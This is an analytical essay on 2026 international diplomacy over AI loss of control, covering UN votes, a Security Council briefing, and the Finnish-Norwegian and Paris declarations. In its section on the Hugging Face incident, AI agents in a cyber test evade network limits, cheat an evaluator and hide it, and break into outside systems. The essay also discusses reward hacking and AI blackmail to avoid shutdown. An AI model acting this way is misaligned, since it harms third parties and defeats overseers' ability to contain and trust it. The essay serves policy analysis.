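The consensus on the UN's role broke down in November. The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on a UN press release of 25 November. Kommersant reports 42 abstentions. On either count, fewer than half of the participating states voted in favour.

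Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored the draft. It has 13 paragraphs, excludes military uses and calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of AI systems. According to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026), the draft is meant to review the first year of the panel and the Dialogue and confirm governments' support for both. The draft also affirms the UN's central coordinating role and stresses technology transfer, digital sovereignty and the digital divide.

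Much of this repeats what the Assembly had already accepted by consensus, and most of the objections concerned procedure and emphasis:

- The United States argued that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.
- Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussion had begun.
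- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its own objections mainly procedural.
- Britain said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus.

According to RAPSI, other governments accused Russia during the talks of creating parallel negotiations, quoting selectively from the Geneva co-chairs' summary and giving too much attention to open-source technology. Russia removed the most disputed passages but could not win these governments over. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said afterwards that some states had opposed the priority given to developing countries and the concern about a few companies and countries holding most of the technology.

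Both sides have a point. Developing countries have an interest in the issues that Russia chose, and Cuba argued that they needed a meaningful role in making the rules. But Mexico, which voted in favour, asked others to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. A new resolution each year could let governments reinterpret those mandates whenever they disliked the results. The sponsors probably affected the vote too, because few Western governments would have wanted to follow Russia's lead on an international institution during its war in Ukraine.

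The split was unusually deep, even for a committee that took recorded votes on 12 of the 13 texts it approved. Resolutions on trade and on sand and dust storms each drew only three votes against. A month earlier, 163 states in the First Committee had supported negotiations on autonomous weapons, a much bigger commitment than Russia's draft called for.

None of the reported objections concerned loss of control, so the vote is weak evidence of how much support a norm on it has. Norway, for example, voted against the draft although it has joined Finland in an international call for human control of AI. The vote is better evidence about the UN as a platform for such a norm. Norm entrepreneurs who want the Assembly to adopt a rule on control now have to work in a forum where governments disagree even over praise for its own institutions. Arms Control Today reports that the United States had already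 objected to a resolution on military AI as a step towards centralised global governance.

The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December. The panel and the Dialogue can continue without the draft because their mandate comes from resolution 79/325. The Dialogue meets again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, with the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in that meeting.

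## The Hugging Face incident and the Security Council

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance ended on 7 July 2026, and its points of agreement did not include loss of control. Nine days later Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. By 23 September ministers were discussing such agents at the UN Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI.

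### The break-in and its disclosure

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, between May and July the agents got around limits on their network access, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No person directed the individual steps. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days.

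Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no tampering with its public models. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its models were responsible. They had been looking for the answers to their test and took them from Hugging Face. OpenAI had left its usual safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities. One model was an unreleased prototype, which the company then deactivated and encrypted.

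Other cases soon came to light. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's agents also had a part in a May incident at RubyGems, a software distributor, and that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached outside systems during similar tests. None of these incidents did great damage. The non-profit 80,000 Hours has ranked loss of control as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, but even its *'Warning shots' for AI* stresses what such incidents may lead to more than the harm they have done.

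### Why some events change agendas

Many worse accidents have had no effect on international politics. The political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of American health and transport policy. He described three largely independent streams: the problems officials notice, the proposals specialists are working on, and political conditions such as the public mood. Policy is most likely to change when someone brings the three together while a "policy window" is open, and windows often close quickly. A disaster can open one, but Kingdon found that disasters seldom make a subject prominent on the agenda by themselves. They have more effect when they confirm an existing worry or resemble other recent events.

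Thomas Birkland examined focusing events more closely in *After Disaster* (1997), which compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. He defines such an event as sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come, and the public learns of it at almost the same time as policymakers. Its effect depends heavily on whether an organised group uses it to press for change. Scientists and engineers used earthquakes to press for better preparation, but no comparable group did so after hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock over legislation partly because bills already existed.

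An event therefore needs someone ready to explain it and somewhere for them to do so. The Hugging Face incident meets Birkland's definition mainly because it suggested that greater harm was possible, and many people were ready to explain it. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, already had a list of warning signs for loss of control. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* applied that list to the agents' behaviour.

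Others drew different lessons. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, blamed secrecy. He asked OpenAI to release the details and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. But the loss-of-control account had an unusual advantage because OpenAI, the company at fault, partly shared it. In Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson called the incident "an important moment for AI safety".

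The early official responses came from the United States and included questions from Congress and demands by 15 state attorneys general that OpenAI preserve evidence. People who saw the incident as an international problem could then say so at three UN events in September.

### Türk's red lines

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, opened a session of the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 7 September with a half-hour speech, mostly about war, repression and inequality. In the speech, *HRC63* (Türk, 2026), he also shared industry insiders' concern that advanced AI could pose an existential risk. He said that AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off, "is AI that is too powerful". He named no system, but a Reuters report carried by Citizen Digital, *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026),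 connected the warning to Hugging Face.

Türk asked the countries that host AI developers or belong to their supply chains, rather than all UN members, to agree on red lines, and he wanted independent verification. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) contrasts his demand for limits on what AI systems are able to do with EU law, which prohibits certain uses of AI, such as scoring citizens' behaviour. Türk did not explain how to recognise a system that is too powerful before it escapes, and the Human Rights Council cannot bind states. But he did put the idea of a limit on capabilities on the UN's record.

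### The panel's brief

The scientific panel released an unedited version of its brief on the incident on 21 September so that it would reach world leaders as they arrived in New York. Bengio said in the press release that the three conditions for loss of control "came together in a real system, not a laboratory". The agents had a misaligned goal, which was to obtain the answers instead of solving the problems. They were capable enough to reach another company's servers, and the test environment did not contain them.

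The brief traces the first condition to training. Developers reward a model for high scores, so it can learn to score well without doing the intended task (reward hacking) or to interfere with the scoring itself (reward tampering). The panel found that more capable misaligned agents are better at finding loopholes and concealing their actions. Stopping these agents therefore does not show that people could stop more capable ones. The panel also pointed out that failures can cross borders and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to notice every pattern.

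The panel distinguished what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do, and called the incident a warning. Whether it counts as loss of control depends on the definition. For several days nobody was reliably constraining the agents, which arguably meets the panel's definition. But the companies did stop them, with bearable losses, so the incident does not meet the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report*.

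Bengio's contrast between a real system and a laboratory only partly fits this incident. The agents attacked a real company, but they started from a test that instructed them to look for ways to attack, with safeguards off. OpenAI had asked for the aggression, so it is weak evidence of a misaligned goal. Better evidence is that the agents chose an outside target and tried to hide their cheating, which OpenAI had not asked them to do.

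### Misalignment or negligence

Tucker and colleagues replied in October that the system had worked as built. They argue that harmful shortcuts were the logical result because OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and barely enforced any limits. They also object to the brief's language, such as its description of agents as willingly making a "sacrifice" for their group. In their view, a model's written reasoning is only text that is plausible given its training and input, and treating it as evidence of intentions shifts blame from the company to the model. They add that existing liability law already gives governments enough reason to act, without a disputed theory about catastrophe.

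The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concedes more than this criticism suggests. It wrote in its press release that the "default interpretation and immediate lesson" was neglect of basic cybersecurity. The brief explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which results from companies' choices about training, testing and access. OpenAI was entirely responsible for the environment, one of Bengio's three conditions.

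Negligence better explains how the agents got out than what they did. The critics describe agents taking a harmful shortcut because it leads to a higher score. This is close to what the panel means by misalignment, so their description supports the panel's diagnosis even though they reject the word. Their complaint about human-sounding language is fair, but a program can conceal its cheating whether or not it has a mind.

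The cases at Anthropic do not settle the dispute, because they could mean either that common training methods produce such agents, as the panel suspects, or that several companies test carelessly. Tucker and colleagues suspect that companies also publicise these failures to make their models seem powerful. A well-secured test would be more informative. If agents in such a test kept searching for a way out and hiding their attempts, tighter security alone would not be enough.

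The critics are too confident about liability. The brief calls it an established way to make companies bear the costs of unsafe activity, but raises questions about how to prove causation in court, what reasonable care means for advanced AI, and who would pay for losses too large for one firm. Hutchins also sees a gap in criminal law, because hacking a website is an offence only if done knowingly. National courts also struggle when the company is abroad. On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Shared rules on incidents would be useful to governments even if negligence were the whole explanation.

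### The Security Council in 2023, 2025 and 2026

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under Britain's presidency. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was one of the briefers. The discussion was general, although China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", as ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports. The United States convened a second formal meeting in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025).

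South Korea organised the September 2025 debate, which was mostly about military uses of AI. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* records Guterres calling for human control over every use of force, while African leaders warned of digital colonialism. Bengio listed loss of human control as a risk alongside malicious use and the concentration of power. The American delegate dismissed "so-called 'existential risks'" as an ideological fixation. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* contrasts this debate with the General Assembly's meeting the next day, which excluded military questions and covered AI's social, economic and scientific effects. Loss of control was not the main subject of either meeting.

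France made it a main subject on 23 September 2026, when its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired a briefing on frontier AI. The incident probably influenced what the meeting covered more than whether it took place, since the Council had discussed AI in each of the three previous years and France had been active in AI diplomacy since before the Paris summit. But a year earlier there would have been no obvious reason to invite the head of Hugging Face. Other events also helped, including further intrusions by agents and calls within the industry to slow down. Kingdon thought a focusing event needed this kind of accumulation.

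France still had to explain why AI fell within the Security Council's responsibility for peace and security. It argued that AI gives more people access to expertise they could use for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. That argument concerns misuse, and the Council's authority over an agent that nobody directed is harder to establish because, as the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) points out, the Council was set up to deal with identifiable actors and attributable conduct.

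### What the four speakers wanted

Bengio, Delangue, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the ministers. Their requests, mostly as reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), overlapped considerably.

| Speaker | Incident reporting | Oversight of models | Other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | A common definition and a shared mechanism | Licences for frontier AI | Agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
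| Altman | Fast, accurate reports and secure channels for sharing threats | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks | No building of systems without strong evidence that they can be kept safe |
| Amodei | Notice of incidents that matter to global security | Common tests for loss of control and misuse, with verification | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons |
| Delangue | Compulsory sharing of full records of what agents did | Global standards for monitoring | Wider use of open-source AI |

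All four speakers wanted incident reporting, so it has the broadest support among them of any proposed norm. The licences Bengio requested would restrict companies much more. In July he had declined to make recommendations on behalf of the panel he co-chairs, and his requests in September may make it harder for governments to separate the panel's findings from his own opinions.

Altman and Amodei were unusual norm entrepreneurs because they were asking governments to restrain their own industry. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) quotes Altman as saying, "We could lose control of the future to AI." *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (Reuters, 2026) reports that he also said laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Both men may believe restraint is needed and also expect to benefit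 from it, because common standards would apply to their rivals too, as the limits on CFCs did to DuPont's.

Bengio acknowledged in the meeting that many people regard the companies' warnings as a marketing stunt, but said that the agents' behaviour is well documented and that independent experts have validated it. This is a good answer about the behaviour, though the Institute for Security and Technology notes that METR's outside review was to be brief and limited to specific questions. Bengio also rejected the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice. He told the Council that the companies can slow down, and that they had said they would if they could.

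Altman's most demanding proposal would put the burden of proof on developers, as the landmine campaign put it on armies. But no international authority exists to judge the evidence, so for now each company would assess its own. Delangue, whose company the agents attacked, had interests too, since his business depends on the open-source AI he recommended. He also warned against science-fiction imagery and against describing AI as if it were human, and in this he was closer to Tucker and colleagues than to Bengio.

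### A briefing without a decision

The Council does not appear to have adopted anything at the briefing, which France convened. Neither the news agencies nor the Center on International Cooperation mentions a resolution or an agreed statement. The United States used the meeting to oppose any new global governance structure, and it could veto a binding decision.

The Center on International Cooperation thinks that even a new subsidiary body on AI would need more agreement among the permanent members than currently exists. It suggests regular briefings instead, and argues that debates matter in themselves. When governments repeatedly use a phrase such as "meaningful human control", they make some positions harder to defend and may gradually create customary law. So far, this repetition has helped the norm on weapons more than a norm on AI systems, because governments in the Council have mostly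 applied the phrase to the use of force. Altman applied it to advanced AI in general, but a company's statements do not count as state practice.

Britain offered the most definite follow-up. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the company heads that governments could not leave prevention to them. He promised to make control of AI central to the G20's discussions when Britain takes over the presidency in 2027, and to seek a single set of global safety standards there.

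## The Finnish-Norwegian call and the Paris declaration

Finland and Norway organised the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, issued two days before the Security Council's briefing. In it, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission declared that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control". In November 2026 France brought together a smaller group of governments and several leading AI companies to endorse a longer text, which mentions loss of control by name. Neither text is legally binding. These groups are the nearest equivalent in AI to the Ottawa coalition against landmines, which went ahead without waiting for every government.

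### Three requests

The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, released the Call on 21 September, the day the UN's scientific panel published its brief on the Hugging Face incident. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Without naming a company, the signatories describe AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access". They make three requests:

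1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

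The Call therefore supports three of the five candidate norms: human control, mandatory testing and incident reporting. It contains no red lines and no ban on superintelligence.

None of its wording is binding. The strongest word is "must", but the sentence about human control does not specify who has to keep AI under control or what would count as failure. "Mandatory" is weaker than it seems because it appears in a request to companies, which cannot make testing mandatory for their competitors. The signatory governments could require testing by law for models sold in their countries, but they did not commit to doing so. They were most cautious about the institution, which they only want to "explore". Stubb was firmer in the press release from the President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) ("President Stubb and the prime minister of Norway"), where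 he urged UN members to act to bring such institutions into existence.

OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, so testing before release would not have prevented the incident that prompted the Call. Independent evaluators would have helped only if they had examined how OpenAI contained its models as well as what the models could do.

For the proposed institution to work, governments would have to define a capability threshold, which the AI summits failed to do, agree on how to measure it, and make someone responsible for reporting when a model crosses it. They would also have to decide what a meeting of states could do next. A summary by the Norwegian news agency NTB, printed in Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen's *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (2026) ("Støre in international AI initiative"), makes the institution sound stricter than it is. In NTB's version it would summon states that cross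 the limits, but in the English text it would convene states when thresholds are crossed, which is closer to raising an alarm than to holding a trial. Governments that host AI companies could accept this more easily, but it would not stop a company from continuing after a threshold is crossed.

The two organisers also left open whether development should slow down. Støre said in the press release that work on the most advanced models must proceed at a pace that lets people keep control. Stubb named three options and chose cooperation. In the Norwegian version, the other two are to compete or to slow development, while the Finnish version has "withdraw" instead of the latter. The Call itself contains no request to slow down.

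### Who signed the Call

| Region | Countries at launch |
|---|---|
| Europe | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, Spain |
| Middle East | Bahrain, Turkey, United Arab Emirates |
| Asia | Kazakhstan, Singapore |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| North America | Canada |
| Oceania | Australia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | None |

Sources differ on how many leaders and countries signed the Call. The Finnish press release reports 22 leaders from 20 countries. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports 21 countries and the European Commission, and the Future of Life Institute reported 22 countries. The counts probably differ because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission, so there are more signatories than countries. The Call remained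 open to other leaders after its launch.

More than half of the signatory countries are European. The largest countries that did not sign were the United States, China, India, Japan, Britain and France. Sweden was the only Nordic country missing, and no Latin American government signed, although Brazil and Mexico had been among the most active supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* ("Call to strengthen control of AI") warns against treating a missing signature as opposition. France, for example, held its own meeting seven weeks later, and its declaration cites the Call with approval.

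### What medium-sized states can offer

Finland and Norway are norm entrepreneurs in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, but they have almost no frontier AI of their own to give up. A medium-sized country that renounced landmines put part of the ban into effect on its own territory, whereas Norway's declaration that frontier models must stay under control changes nothing in the laboratories that build them. Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen report that when the broadcaster NRK asked what a call changes, Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, conceded that it was a fair question. He said Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means available, because a few companies in a few countries lead the research and the consequences are global.

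Some signatories have more leverage than Micaelsen's answer implies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced AI chips, and German firms supply essential parts for those machines. The Netherlands is therefore arguably critical to any norm on frontier AI. It signed both the Call and the Paris declaration, but neither text mentions chips or export controls. Restricting these exports to enforce a safety rule would be a far greater commitment than signing a call, because it would hurt the government's own industry and provoke a dispute with a great power.

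The organisers also depend on their reputations. Norway helped lead the campaign to ban landmines and has stayed in the treaty. Finland left the treaty in January 2026, eight months before it asked others to accept limits on AI, and Zaghloul questions the AI initiative for that reason in an article on Finland's new mines. Landmines and AI are different cases, since Finland faces a hostile neighbour that uses mines. But the United States and China could similarly argue that neither can safely hold back on AI while its rival goes ahead.

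### Twenty states and sixty-five

The Call's 20 countries are about 10% of the UN's 193 members. A third would be 65, more than three times as many. Other ways of counting do not close the gap:

| What is counted | States | Share of UN members |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that signed the Call at launch | 20 | 10% |
| Countries that signed the Call or the Paris declaration | 24 | 12% |
| The Call's signatories and all other EU members | 39 | 20% |
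| One third of UN members | 65 | 34% |

The figure of 39 is too high because it counts every EU member as covered by von der Leyen's signature. France's absence from the Call shows that she did not sign on behalf of all of them.

Even if 65 leaders signed the Call, a cascade would not necessarily be near. A president or foreign minister can endorse a statement in an afternoon, and a successor can ignore it. To ratify a treaty, most governments need parliament's approval and often have to change national law, pay for inspections or give up something they own. Other members can then accuse them of breaching it. The Call's heaviest demands are on companies, and most of the leading ones are based in countries that did not sign. Many of the signatories therefore took on almost no burden.

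Finnemore and Sikkink, however, counted the states that supported a landmine ban in May 1997, many of which had yet to sign anything binding. But those governments had endorsed a specific prohibition that would apply to their own armies, while the Call's signatories have agreed on a principle and several steps that others should take. The count of 20 is best understood as the number of governments willing to be seen leading, and it could grow quickly without bringing a binding rule much closer.

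### The Paris declaration

President Macron hosted the second group on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, a yearly conference on international cooperation. About 50 leaders, executives and researchers took part in person or by video. The Élysée, the French president's office, published the resulting commitments as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government published them on Government.nl as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

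The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and four civil society organisations, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. By 10 November the Dutch list had added Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta and the United States did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Only five countries signed both the Call and the Paris declaration.

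The declaration has three parts, and the verbs in each vary in strength.

| Subject | What signatories commit to | What they only recognise or explore |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks; publication of non-sensitive results in a standard format | The role of existing networks of testing bodies |
| Accountability | Compliance with national safety standards; disclosure of models' capabilities and known risks; means of shutting models down | Clearer legal responsibility for large-scale damage, including across borders |
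| Incident reporting | Information sharing and early warning; safe channels for whistleblowers | A shared classification of incidents; a possible mechanism for cooperation |

Loss of control appears in the first part, under which the common framework is to focus on dangerous misuse and on "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". This wording is more explicit than that of Bletchley or Seoul, and it reflects the scientific panel's view that misalignment is one cause of loss of control. But the group behind it is much smaller than the 28 countries, including the United States and China, that signed at Bletchley.

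The developers make the most concrete promise, which is to build in reliable ways of halting any model operations "within their control", even while a model is still in training or only staff can use it. Including internal use fills the gap left by the Call, because it covers models that a company is still testing. The phrase "within their control" limits the promise, since a developer cannot shut down an open-weight model that others have downloaded or an agent that has copied itself to someone else's servers. The mechanism could prevent a loss of control if the company used it early enough, but it would be of little use afterwards.

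Other promises depend on conditions that may not exist. Signatories will comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which adds nothing where there are none. Developers will support independent evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practice, so a company could argue that it already does enough. The signatories want to share timely information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and warning signs, and recognise the value of strengthening existing arrangements to do so. However, they set no deadline for reports and do not specify who must receive them. The French and Dutch versions list verification among the areas where quick results are urgent, but the Canadian version omits it.

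The declaration gives developers and governments separate responsibilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic accepted theirs even though their own government did not sign. Critics can now hold both companies to a public promise, which they cannot do with the UN's texts. But a company can abandon such a promise when its management or its competitors change, and no government at the meeting committed to punishing one that did.

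### Why critics want more than calls

Stanciuc reports that the French AI safety organisation CeSIA, which helped organise the 2025 call for red lines, considers the Paris declaration too weak. The signatories did not agree on shared limits to risk, so each company can still decide for itself when a model is too dangerous.

The Future of Life Institute had already made a broader criticism in September, after the week's speeches and statements at the UN. Its president, Anthony Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed calls for coordination but said that the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions". He wanted every country to:

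- license AI companies, which would have to guarantee that systems are safe and controllable before developing them and again before releasing them;
- make companies liable for harm, with criminal liability for executives if the harm is significant;
- halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement;
- exclude companies from its market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements.

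Excluding companies from markets is the most important of these proposals for medium-sized states, because it contradicts Micaelsen's claim that they have no other solution. Germany, Spain, Canada and Australia cannot regulate a laboratory in California, but they can decide what its owner may sell to their citizens. The ozone treaty's trade limits similarly made it costly for countries to stay outside the treaty. The threat would be much stronger if many countries made it together, since a small country that excluded a leading model alone would mainly deprive itself.

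Exclusion would also have limits, because a company could keep a dangerous model for internal use and sell an older one abroad, and an agent that escaped from the company's servers could still cross borders. Licensing before development would deal with this, but only the laboratories' home governments could enforce it. Aguirre's demand for a guarantee, like earlier proposals that developers prove their models safe, could also stop development altogether, which few of the Call's signatories have said they want.

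A gradual approach is easier to defend for testing and incident reporting, where governments need common terms and trained staff before they can enforce rules, but harder if AI advances faster than diplomacy. Neither the Call nor the Paris declaration sets a date for negotiating a binding agreement, whereas Axworthy gave the landmine coalition fourteen months.

### Testing institutes and the G20

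The most specific follow-up so far is the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which Micaelsen and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, signed on 12 November. The two countries plan to strengthen cooperation between the UK AI Security Institute and AI Norway on testing models and to exchange knowledge about the risks of advanced systems. This would give Norway some of the technical expertise it needs to judge developers' claims for itself. The statement also covers computing infrastructure and the joint development of military AI, and it creates no legal rights or obligations.

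The ministers also want British and Norwegian initiatives to reinforce each other in international forums. Britain did not sign the Call at its launch, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the British presidency of the G20, according to Stanciuc. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) ("International security of AI") reports after the Paris meeting that Britain still intends to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. Eight of the G20's 19 member countries have signed the Call or the Paris declaration: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Africa and Turkey. But the G20 adopts its declarations by consensus, so Britain would need the agreement of the other eleven, which include the United States and China.

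## Where the United States and China stand

Companies in the United States and China build almost all frontier AI, so a norm on loss of control could fail if these two governments rejected it, even if most others accepted it. The American government opposes new international rules on AI. China says it supports such rules under the UN, but it has accepted few specific duties. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents.

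The United States and China are critical for different reasons. The United States could impose a testing rule on most frontier developers by itself because they operate under its laws. China matters partly because Americans cite it as the reason not to slow down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown in September but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Chinese laboratories also publish many open-weight models, which no government can recall once people have downloaded them.

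### Why Washington refuses

President Trump rejected an international scheme for AI at the General Assembly in September 2026. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasts his call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Chinese leader Xi Jinping's position. On 23 September, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure", Borenstein and Peltz report. He also warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation.

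The Hugging Face incident had not changed this position. A year earlier, Kratsios had told the Council that his government would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI, the Arms Control Association reports.

The administration gives several reasons. It regards AI as a source of economic growth that restrictive rules would slow, and Kratsios told the Council that the United States wants its allies and partners to share the benefits. It also sees AI as a race, and Trump told reporters in Ireland in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Finally, it distrusts China, its main rival. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Kratsios alleged in a memo that Chinese organisations were stealing the most advanced American models on an industrial scale. A government that believes this will expect China to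 use any agreement to catch up.

Trump can hold this view without believing that AI is safe. Suppose that rushing raises a country's chance of winning the race by q and the chance of a catastrophe by d. If winning is worth W and a catastrophe would cost L, rushing pays when

qW > dL.

Two governments can agree that an AI catastrophe would ruin both of them and race anyway, if each thinks that rushing adds little to the risk. Suppose a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as winning is good, and rushing raises a government's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. That government gains by rushing if it thinks this raises the chance of catastrophe by less than 0.2 percentage points. The analysts whom ABC News interviewed described out-of-control AI as a shared threat in theory, but disagreed about how likely it was. The UN's scientific panel has given no probability, so each government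 can use its own estimate.

These reasons are stronger arguments against a pause than against the more modest proposals. All four guest speakers at the Council meeting asked for incident reporting, which does not require anyone to stop developing AI. A company could report an agent's escape without giving away anything worth stealing, although full records of the agent's actions might reveal something about how the company trains its models.

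### A competing norm

The United States is also promoting its own norm. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he asked governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction. He also urged them to seek "innovation sovereignty", which means contributing to new breakthroughs instead of trying to own every part of the supply chain. In September Kratsios pressed the G20 for lighter regulation, according to TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI* (2026).

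The political scientist Alan Bloomfield calls actors that defend the status quo against a new norm "antipreneurs" and argues that they usually have the advantage. They only have to prevent a decision, which is easiest in a consensus forum such as the G20. Russia's position is somewhat similar to that of the United States. According to Xinhua, Russia's deputy representative told the Security Council that people must keep control of AI but that each state should decide how.

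The US government accepts some restraints on AI. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June because of the US government, not for technical or business reasons. By stopping models on its own authority, the administration has accepted that a state may do so, but it refuses to give other states a say in the decision.

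### Opposition at home

Many Americans want more restraint than their government does. In AP-NORC's poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought development was too slow. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, cited in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

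Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The magazine Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover existing systems. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

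Until a norm reaches its tipping point, governments usually adopt it only under pressure from their own citizens, so public pressure is the sign to look for in a country that has refused. The signs of it are still weak. People who worry about AI may still vote on other issues, and neither result shows what Americans think of an international agreement. A treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999.

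### What China asks for

China is not opposed to international oversight of AI within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). At the Security Council on 23 September, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with risks within AI itself and risks from its effects, Xinhua reports. Risks within AI itself could include loss of control, though Xinhua does not report that he used the term. He was more specific about military AI, where he wanted humans to always make the final decision.

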